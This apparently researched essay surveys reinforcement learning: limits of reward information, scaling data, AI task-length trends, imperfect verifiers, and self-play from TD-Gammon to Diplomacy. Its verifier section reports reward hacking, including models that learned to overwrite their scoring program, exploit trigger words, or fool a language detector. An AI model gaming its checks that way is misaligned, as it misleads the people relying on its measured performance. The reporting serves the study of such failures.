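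Comparing attempts with one another also provides a training signal. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) supplements the usual verdicts with a measure of agreement among a group's answers. This raised a small model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 6.0 points over ordinary GRPO (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.6) in almost the same training time. The gain fell to 2.1 points when the model had four tries at each problem.

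The strongest reply to Ord is that a verdict is valuable because of pretraining, which has already given the model most of its knowledge and many ways of approaching a problem. Reinforcement learning may then only need to select among those approaches, and picking one of 1,024 equally likely approaches takes ten bits. The model that became R1-Zero could already solve about one AIME problem in six, so some of its attempts contained good reasoning, and the training made that reasoning more common.

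Selection still needs some successes to work on, so developers start with easier problems or give partial credit. Ord reconciles his figures with the success of reasoning models differently. He suspects that reinforcement learning builds deep ability in the areas it trains, but less breadth than pretraining does.

### What the scaling data showed

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, also from October 2025, Ord looked for the inefficiency in charts that OpenAI had published about its reasoning models o1 and o3. Developers can use more computing to train a model or to let the finished model think longer about each question. Thinking 100 times as long typically raised a score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in o1's reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Across o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 26%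 to 88%. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning needed twice as many tenfold increases in computing as longer thinking did for the same gain.

He also made a rougher comparison with pretraining. Other researchers had estimated that a hundredfold increase in training has the same effect as about a thousandfold increase in thinking time. Combining this with his own result, he estimated that reinforcement learning would need about a millionfold increase to have that effect.

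The evidence is weak in places. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, the direct evidence on training came from versions of a single mathematics contest, and Ord called the comparison with pretraining an educated guess.

Information per token does not explain these results well. If each token of reinforcement learning taught the model 30,000 times less, a developer would need 30,000 times the computing to reach any given score. On a chart with computing on a logarithmic scale, the curve would move to the right and stay just as steep. Ord's charts show a shallower curve. In an online discussion of the essays, he agreed that the curve the theory predicts has the wrong shape to explain the data fully.

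A small experiment also suggests that task length by itself mainly shifts the curve. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) trained networks to label handwritten digits, with an immediate reward for each correct label. They varied how far back the training algorithm spread the credit for each reward, up to a horizon of 256 steps. A longer horizon mostly changed the coefficient of the power law relating compute to the best network size, and had little effect on the exponent. But this was a toy problem, and its longest horizon was thousands of times shorter than a million-token attempt.

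Part of the shallower slope may come from answers getting longer during training. R1-Zero's answers grew by about one token per training step. If length rises in proportion to the number of steps, total computing rises with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much computing allows only ten times as many steps. That would make the curve half as steep as the curve for pretraining. Ord's estimate of a millionfold against a hundredfold implies that it is only a third as steep, so longer answers would account for only part of the gap. Developers can limit answer length, which may partly remedy the problem.

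### Have long tasks become a barrier?

Ord expected cheap gains from reinforcement learning to end soon. They had been cheap because companies initially spent so little on it. In his illustrative figures, a tenfold increase in that spending between o1 and o3 might have raised total training costs by only about 10%. Once a company spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. He thought the leading laboratories were close to that point, and that one more tenfold increase after GPT-5 would be the last cheap one.

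The length of the tasks that models can complete gives an indirect test. The evaluation group METR pays skilled people to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of their success rate against human time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model should succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, which is usually much less. These tasks favour reinforcement learning because a program can check success on them.

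Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days. The doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, though Greenblatt noted that large increases in reinforcement learning had not caused any very large jumps. In early 2026, the online analysis *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing.

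Growth had not slowed by November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that Kinniment and colleagues found recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is again about tenfold a year. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted that models would reach 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her prediction was much too low.

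These results count against the idea that long tasks would soon stop progress. If tokens rise in proportion to human time, Ord's guess of a million tokens for 90 minutes implies about 27 million for a 40-hour task, with far less information per token than the level that worried him in 2025. But a model that can finish a week-long task may have trained mostly on shorter ones, or on long ones with partial credit. The results are also compatible with Ord's narrower claim about the cost of reinforcement learning. Longer thinking, better pretraining and better methods could all have contributed to the results, and the laboratories do not publish enough about their spending to separate the effects.

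The exact time horizons are much less certain than the trend. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's (2026) January 2026 set of 228 tasks included 31 that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of those. Most human times in the November set are also estimates. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the older data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a similar trend on a separate benchmark, with a doubling time of about 4.8 months, using human times estimated by a language model.

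A tenfold increase in task length doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Models perform much worse on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates with data on tasks that OpenAI and Google employees give their companies' models. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google. The 80% standard is stricter than the usual 50%. Under the formula in METR (2026), the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β), where β describes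 how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model that completes half of its eight-hour tasks would complete 80% of its two-hour tasks.

Naam's ratios compare 80% with 80%, so the stricter standard doesn't explain the gap. Some of it may come from his method, which converts scores on a general index of AI ability into METR's measure. The tasks also differ, since METR's are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while an employee's task often depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the company's code. METR also found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

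## What happens when the checker is sometimes wrong?

The training methods described so far depend on the verifier being right, but real verifiers make two kinds of mistake. A false positive accepts a wrong attempt, as when a test suite never tries an empty list and so passes a median function that crashes on one. A false negative rejects a right attempt, as when the answer key has "1/2" and the verifier marks "0.5" wrong. The damage depends partly on how common these mistakes are, but much more on whether the model can learn to cause them.

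### How error rates slow learning

Researchers often combine the two error rates into one number, Youden's index:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

The false positive rate is the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of right attempts that it rejects. Youden's J is 1 minus the sum of these two rates. A perfect checker has a J of 1, one that accepts or rejects at random has a J of 0, and one that accepts wrong attempts more often than right ones has a J below 0.

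Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, so that J is 0.7. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1, a gap equal to J. If a quarter of the model's answers are right, the average reward is 0.275. Right answers score 0.525 above that average and wrong ones 0.175 below it, compared with 0.75 and 0.25 under a perfect checker. Both differences are 70% as large, but the reward still favors right answers.

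Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to a model over a whole training run with GRPO, the method that scores each answer against the others in its group. In the simplest case, with one right and one wrong way to answer a question, they found that

rate of change of w = −η × (J / σ) × [w(1 − w)]²

Here w is the probability that the model answers wrongly, η sets the size of each update, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. None of the other terms can be negative, so the sign of J determines whether wrong answers become more or less common. When J is above 0, wrong answers become steadily rarer. When J is 0, the rewards don't push accuracy up or down, and it drifts randomly with sampling. When J is below 0, wrong answers earn more than right ones on average, so the model gets worse. Rad and colleagues also trained a small model on Python problems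 while deliberately corrupting the verdicts. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

In this analysis, a faulty checker slows training but doesn't change where the model ends up, as long as J is above 0. A J of 0.5 means roughly twice as many steps. The delay is worse near the end of training, when nearly every answer is right. A perfect checker makes a rare mistake stand out from its group, but if the checker also rejects some right answers, the mistake is hard to tell from the false alarms. Quadrupling the number of steps then leaves a quarter of the remaining errors, compared with a sixteenth if the checker never rejects a right answer.

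Real training runs also stop before they reach the long run. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, points out that the Python models scored 20.8 with a clean checker. At a J of 0.3, they scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. False positives probably did more harm because most of the models' answers were wrong, so the checker had more chances to accept a wrong answer.

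### How accurate real checkers are

Programs that compare a mathematical answer with a key rarely accept a wrong answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they rejected 14% of right answers on average. They rejected more right answers when a stronger model wrote them and when the problems were harder, because answers to harder problems can often be written in many ways. Gupta and Joshi report that one such checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives on a standard mathematics test, which gives a J of about 0.90. A language model judging answers on the same test had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, for a J of about 0.50.

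Many of these rejections come from how an answer is written, not from its mathematics. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote about 5,000 correct answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. In one of them, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the wrong rejections. Another accepted wrong answers when the numbers were large. It allowed an error of one part in 10,000, so once the right answer reached 10,000, it accepted every answer that was off by one. Models don't write all these variants equally often, so Xin's figures are not error rates for real training. But Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by a checker were correct.

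Software tests more often err by accepting wrong work. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs with tests for the repair. Rajan asked a language model to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug, then compared how each passing patch and the project's own repair behaved. On 22.4% of the tasks, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the real one. With a stronger model, the figure was 57.8%. Not every difference is an error, and counting only differences on cases described in the bug report lowers the figures to 8.2% and 21.8%.

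Without the comparison with the real repair, the first figure would have been 28.6%, because on three tasks the supposedly wrong patches were the correct fix. Gupta and Joshi quote a similar figure, 28.5%, from an earlier version of Rajan's audit.

Rajan also found wrong patches in the data that trained one open coding agent, although nobody had asked for them. A language model reviewed the evidence on 873 attempts that had passed their tests and judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. Two other model reviews put the range between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no person checked them. Tests can also reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found this problem in at least 59.4% of them.

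### Random errors and learnable errors

The J index assumes that a checker's mistakes are random, meaning that they depend only on whether an answer is right. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested how many random errors a model can tolerate in training. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on mathematics problems and reversed all the rewards for a random 40% of the questions. The model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, against 75.9% with correct rewards. This is less surprising given that a 40% error rate in each direction leaves J at 0.2, which is low but positive. Training failed at 50%, where J is 0.

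Lv and colleagues reported that the model scored 5% before training, but Huang and colleagues measured the untrained model at 64.6% on MATH-500, and *Mirage or Method?* (2025) gives 40.8%. Much of the rise from 5% was therefore probably the model learning to present its answers in the form the checker expected. Lv and colleagues also trained the model with rewards for stock phrases such as "First I need to", without checking any answers, and it still reached 70.2% before its answers grew too long and its accuracy fell.

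Other models tolerated much less noise. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although J was still 0.4. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that gains from noisy or random rewards on Qwen2.5 models do not carry over to Llama or to OLMo, another open model. One possible reason is that Qwen2.5's training data contained test problems. Gupta and Joshi note that a mathematics version of Qwen2.5, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model had probably seen many of these problems before.

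Systematic errors depend on some feature of the question or the answer, such as its wording, and the model may be able to change that feature. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error by training small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They built different faults into the checker, but they still knew the model's true accuracy because they could compute every answer exactly. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B, which started at 20.6% accuracy.

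| Fault in the checker | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing the word "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing the word "python" | 0.6% |

The last fault left the model far worse than it had been before training. At the start, ordinary answers were right, and so earned a reward, about one time in five. Answers containing the word "python" earned a reward every time, so GRPO made them more common. The model began to write something that looked like a program and then invent its output, rather than just adding the word to its usual working. When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the model mostly did the sum in the normal way after that first word, so its accuracy improved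 until nearly every answer earned a reward and there was little difference in reward left to train on.

This could not have been predicted from J. If one wrong answer in twenty contains the word at the start of training, J is 0.95. J falls as more wrong answers contain the word, but it can't go below 0, because the checker still accepts every right answer. Rad and colleagues' formula would therefore predict that learning slows and perhaps stalls, but not that the model loses its ability to add. The formula assumes that a checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer, but this checker accepted only those containing the word, and training made them more common.

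Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome of a fault like this depended mostly on how often the model already produced the feature that triggered it, and on whether answers containing that trigger were better or worse than average by the true standard. Common triggers caused collapse when they appeared in bad answers and a plateau when they appeared in good ones. Rare triggers that appeared in bad answers usually died out before they could do harm. A checker with a lower error rate was not always safer. In one test, the checker accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer. Accepting them on only one side reduced its initial errors but produced a worse model, probably because the rewards then pushed every estimate in the same direction.

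Systematic false negatives did much less damage because the model could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to do the math in Chinese and then improved about as usual, though with a delay. OLMo instead inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

### Reward hacking

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its measured score without doing the intended task better. This requires no plan to cheat, because if one of the many things the model tries happens to exploit a weakness in the checker, training makes that behaviour more common, just as it would reinforce a good idea.

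Gupta and Joshi collect cases from outside arithmetic experiments. In one experiment, the model serving as judge favored a certain stock opening, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became that opening. In another, the model could overwrite the program that scored it. By the end, it did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. Such habits can also spread from one model to another. When researchers trained six models on example answers, of which only 1.2% contained reward hacking, two began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed.

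Models don't always learn to exploit a flawed checker. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of a Python benchmark whose tests let some wrong programs through. The flawed tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on separate problems changed by only 0.2, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 800 steps. A weak model may never find the flaw in its checker. Rajan's comparison of two attacking models suggests that stronger models will find more flaws, because the stronger one got past the tests on more than twice as many tasks. Tests good enough to train one generation of models may therefore be inadequate for the next.

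A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to whether a model can learn to fool it. Huang and colleagues trained a small language model to recognise correct answers, and it did so more accurately than the general-purpose model they had started from. When the two were used as checkers in reinforcement learning, the policy learned to fool the more accurate one. According to Gupta and Joshi, that checker's rewards began to diverge from the true scores at about step 450. The fixed answers had come from other models, which had never trained against that checker and so had not learned to fool it.

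Developers can fix many of the flaws they find. Gupta and Joshi report that tightening the graders for one set of tasks cut the rate of exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the rate of real success. Fixing false negatives also helps modestly. Huang and colleagues used a general-purpose model to recheck every answer that the rule-based checker rejected, which raised the average score across six mathematics tests from 55.0 to 57.3 and lengthened training by about a quarter.

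### "Good enough" or "destructive"?

Two papers from 2026 appear to contradict each other on how much faulty rewards matter. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and reversed the rewards of whole groups of answers at random. Average scores stayed within 1 point of clean training at every tested error rate up to 20%, stayed within about 2 points at 30%, and fell substantially from 40% upwards. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a mathematics model with wrong answer keys. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

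The type of error accounts for much of the difference. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model was given a problem. Reversing a group's rewards exactly reverses its push on the model, so with a 20% chance of reversal the average push is 0.8 − 0.2, or 60% of its normal strength. Over many encounters, correct pushes cancel the wrong ones. Zhu and Kang took their wrong answer keys from the model's own mistakes and kept them fixed throughout training. Each time the model was given one of these questions, the key rewarded the same mistake, which the model was already prone to make. More training didn't help, and neither did five newer algorithms that other researchers had designed to make training more robust.

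Plesner and colleagues say that the random errors they studied do not represent a checker with persistent blind spots. Zhu and Kang largely agree, and criticise the random-reversal experiment of Lv and colleagues because a rule-based checker makes the same mistake each time it sees the same answer.

The percentages are also hard to compare. Reversing the rewards on 40% of questions leaves a J of 0.2. Wrong keys on 40% of questions lower the average J less, because the checker still rejects most wrong answers to those questions. If a fifth of the model's wrong answers match the wrong key, J averaged over all the questions is 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.52. This may be why the "destructive" errors were milder in one respect. With half the keys wrong, the best of the newer algorithms ended a little more than 3 points behind clean training, while random reversals at 40% and above did substantial damage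 in the other paper. At an error rate of 10%, both papers found a loss of less than 2 points, so their results differ much less than their titles suggest.

Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made. They found and corrected mistakes in 62% of 600 examples sampled from a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Models trained on the uncorrected version were 5 to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected one. Experiments with random noise would not have predicted how much these persistent errors reduced accuracy.

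Some of the disagreement remains. Plesner and colleagues measured their results on only 90 problems, and at 20% errors the uncertainty ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which purely random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Of the 46 studies in their synthesis that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so nobody yet knows how well these tolerances apply to other models.

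### When the noise comes from the world

In many fields, the errors come from the world rather than from a faulty program. If a doctor counts each recovery as a vote for the treatment, J is the difference between the cure rates of the two treatments being compared. If one cures 55% of patients and the other cures 50%, J is 0.05. Because J is positive, the votes will eventually favor the better treatment, but only after the thousands of results needed to detect so small a difference. The fact that errors slow learning without changing its outcome is therefore reassuring only where results are quick and cheap to collect.

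A biased measure is a different problem, and plentiful data makes it worse. If misleading headlines draw more clicks but satisfy fewer customers, training on clicks will favor those headlines, and will do so sooner with more data. The same could happen with a medical measurement that a drug improves without making patients healthier, or with a profit figure that a manager can raise this year at the company's expense later. In the arithmetic experiments, the results depended heavily on whether the flawed measure was positively or negatively correlated with success. In publishing, medicine and business, nobody can compute the true answer to check which is the case.

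Egashira and colleagues found that replacing their faulty checker with a perfect one on one training step in ten was enough to undo most of the damage from faults that caused a plateau. Faults that caused collapse needed the perfect checker on every second step. If the true result takes two years to arrive, checking one round in ten over a thousand rounds would add up to 200 years of waiting, so a field like that has to get the measure it trains on nearly right before training begins.

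## Why did self-play conquer board games, and where did it stop working?

The rules of a board game define winning, so a program can check the result of every game without error. In self-play, the program trains by playing against copies of itself, so the number of results it can learn from depends only on how much computing its developers can afford.

Self-play is older than modern AI. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon network that chose the moves for both sides, starting from random play. After 200,000 games it was about as good as Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. A later version, with some hand-designed features and more training, lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

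### How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero trained

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, first learned to imitate human players and then improved through self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a loop that starts with a network with random weights.

1. The network takes in the board and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
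2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which together form a tree search. Each simulation follows one line of play to a position that the search hasn't reached before. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the running average of every move along the line.
3. The program picks its move at random, favouring the moves that the search tried most often.
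4. When the game ends, the program applies the rules and records +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's, and its estimates closer to the actual results. The updated network then plays the next games.

At each point in a simulation, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

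Q is the move's average evaluation so far, P is the probability the network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Early on, the search tries the moves that the network favours. U shrinks with every visit, so the search gradually relies more on the evaluations.

Suppose the network gives 40% to an obvious capture and 10% to a quiet move elsewhere. The search tries the capture first, but the opponent's best replies turn out to be strong, and by the end it has spent 1,000 of its 1,600 simulations on the quiet move. The training target for the quiet move is then 62.5%, and the network will rate such moves higher in similar positions. For each position, training reduces

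(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the game's result, v is the network's estimate of it, π is the search's probability for each move, and p is the network's.

Search avoids the shortage of information that Ord described in language models. The result of a game carries at most one bit, but the search also produces a set of target probabilities for every move, and a Go game lasts about 150 moves. Search also eases the credit assignment problem, since it judges each move by what could follow it. All of this extra information comes from the rules of the game. The search can work out a move's consequences only because the rules let the program simulate any move exactly.

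AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a similar network to predict human experts' moves. That network predicted the moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. Search remained important after training. The larger network had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

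AlphaZero applied the same loop to three games, with a separate network for each. The table gives the results from *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Stockfish, a leading chess program, and Elmo, a leading shogi program, relied on evaluation rules that people had refined over many years.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Result of a 100-game match |
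|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins and 72 draws against Stockfish |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60 wins and 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero after three days' training |

AlphaZero ran on different hardware from Stockfish and Elmo, so the scores reflect whole systems, not only training methods. Its training times depended on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, which played about 1,360 chess games a second. At 40 milliseconds a move and about 80 moves a game, one machine playing the chess games one at a time would have needed about four and a half years.

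### What board games made easy

Exact rules let a program simulate any move, recognise the end of a game and score it without error. A lost game uses only a few seconds of computing, and the program can then start again from the same position. AlphaZero could therefore train in hours, whereas self-driving cars, which have to handle real roads, have taken two decades to develop.

Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage. A network with random weights would lose every game to Stockfish and learn nothing from the results. Against a copy of itself, it wins about as often as it loses, so each result is as informative as possible. But two copies may explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on bad habits that work well against each other. Tesauro thought backgammon's dice prevented this by forcing variety. Chess and Go have no dice, so AlphaZero added random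 noise to its search.

The last advantage is mathematical, and it applies to games between two players in which one side's gain is the other's loss, known as two-player zero-sum games. In any finite game of this kind,

max over my strategies (min over your strategies (my average result)) = min over your strategies (max over my strategies (my average result)) = v

A strategy may include random choices. The equation means that I can guarantee myself an average of at least v whatever you do, and you can hold me to an average of at most v whatever I do. In a balanced game, v is an even score. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can guarantee that score by choosing each option with probability one-third. When both players use such strategies, neither can gain by changing alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

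In a two-player zero-sum game, a program that reaches the equilibrium by playing only itself will not lose on average to anyone, including people whose style it has never encountered. Most situations outside this class of games offer no such guarantee. For example, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right, because no driver gains by switching alone. A driver who has learned one equilibrium perfectly is still dangerous in a country that uses the other.

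The promise holds only for suitable training methods. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains the problem with rock-paper-scissors. A program that favours rock loses to a new version that favours paper, which loses to one that favours scissors, which loses to rock again. Each version beats the last, but the program makes no real progress. One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the program trains against a mixture of all its past versions. In two-player zero-sum games, that mixture converges to an equilibrium.

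### StarCraft II: too many possibilities to find by chance

StarCraft II is a two-player war game in which each side builds an economy and an army on a map it can only partly see. Each game has a clear winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss, so the theorem applies. The theorem was little help in practice, because a player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before learning the result.

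Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a program that has learned to fight with ground units in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Building aircraft and using them badly would lower its win rate. Using them well takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps, which random variation is very unlikely to produce. The program would still win plenty of games against an equal opponent, but those wins would only teach it to fight better on the ground. DeepMind thought that a program without some prior knowledge would have "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies.

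AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, which was enough to put it above 84% of ranked players. During reinforcement learning, DeepMind penalised it for straying too far from this imitation. It also gave extra rewards for following opening plans and unit choices sampled from human games.

Ordinary self-play and fictitious self-play did not produce strong enough agents, so DeepMind trained a league of twelve. Three main agents, one for each of the game's factions, tried to beat everyone. The other nine, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, and did not have to be good all-round players. The main agents spent half their games on past members of the league, choosing each opponent with a probability proportional to

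(1 − win rate against that opponent)^p

where p controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. If p is 2, an agent meets an opponent that it beats half the time 25 times as often as one that it beats 90% of the time. It never meets one that it always beats, so it spends few games on opponents it has already mastered.

Each of the twelve agents played 16,000 matches at once for 44 days. AlphaStar then played anonymously on the game's official server and ranked above 99.8% of active players. It faced a changing set of opponents, and Vinyals and colleagues note that these games do not directly measure how well it would hold up against someone who played it repeatedly to find its weaknesses. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player, said he could still spot weaknesses.

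### Dota 2: long games and changing rules

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes play against each other for about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the game, made about 20,000 decisions per game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI made self-play work without human games. The program played against its latest version in 80% of games and against older versions in the rest.

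OpenAI still relied on human knowledge to design the reward. A reward only for winning would have come too rarely, so team members who knew the game added rewards for events along the way, such as collecting resources. OpenAI also wrote fixed rules for some decisions, including the order in which heroes buy items. It supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and removed items that let a player control several units at once.

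Long games delayed feedback even inside a simulator. A training game could take up to two hours, and at first the system learned only from complete games. By the time a game ended, the network had changed thousands of times, and the results were often useless or harmful. The final system sent fragments of unfinished games about once a minute, relying on intermediate rewards and the network's own forecast of what would follow. Berner and colleagues found that even a lag of a few minutes slowed learning significantly.

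The game's owner also kept changing the rules. Retraining from scratch after each change would have been too expensive, so OpenAI developed ways to transfer the old network's skill into a new one and did this more than twenty times in ten months. One new version came out eight days before OpenAI Five played the world champions, Team OG, in April 2019. OpenAI Five won 2–0. It then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4% of them. That figure counts as wins 3,140 games that the humans abandoned; without them it is about 99%.

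The whole effort used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing (one is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day). When OpenAI trained a new network from scratch on the final version of the game, it needed about a fifth as much computing and beat the original in over 98% of games. Much of the original computing therefore went into developing the system while the game was changing. Berner and colleagues expect the method to work for any zero-sum contest between two teams if developers can simulate hundreds of thousands of copies of it at once. Many video games meet these conditions, but very little paid work does.

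### Diplomacy and Hanabi: winning with the wrong conventions

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe. The players have to cooperate to compete, because an attack often succeeds only if a neighbour orders a unit to support it, and the two orders have to match exactly. A player may have more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) used self-play and no human games to train a program called DORA to play Diplomacy without negotiation. They first tried a two-player variant with the same map and the same enormous number of possible actions. DORA beat top human players there, averaging a score of 78% over 26 games after an adjustment for luck. It was still far from a perfect equilibrium, since another program trained only to exploit it won 90.5% of their games. The proof that DORA's method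 converges covers an exact version that stores a value for every position, while DORA itself approximates those values with a neural network.

With seven players, the results depended on who else was playing. Players of equal strength would average 14.3% each. The table shows how one copy of a program did against six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games. Bakhtin and colleagues first trained the "human-start" program on human games, then improved it through self-play.

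| Single program | Its six opponents | Single program's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on which run was alone |
| Human-start program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start program | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA is overwhelming among its own kind but mediocre among programs that play like people, and it does even worse among copies from another run of the same method. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the need for allies to match their orders. If two allies could attack a region in either of two ways, a population may settle on one, and a newcomer who expects the other will fail to coordinate. Each convention is a stable equilibrium, like driving on the left or the right. Self-play gives a program no reason to settle on the human convention, but starting from human games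 does. The program that started from human games did best when the researchers kept its suggested moves fixed at the human-like ones and stopped training early.

Self-play worked in six-player poker, which the theorem also doesn't cover but which gives players little reason to cooperate, so the number of players is not the whole explanation.

Later programs kept self-play but tied it to human behaviour. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes Diplodocus, an agent that did well in a 200-game tournament with human players, including experts. The tie to human behaviour matters more when players negotiate. The same paper argues that agents trained from scratch in a cooperative game with free conversation would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Meta therefore trained Cicero, its program for the full game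 with negotiation, on records of human games and messages.

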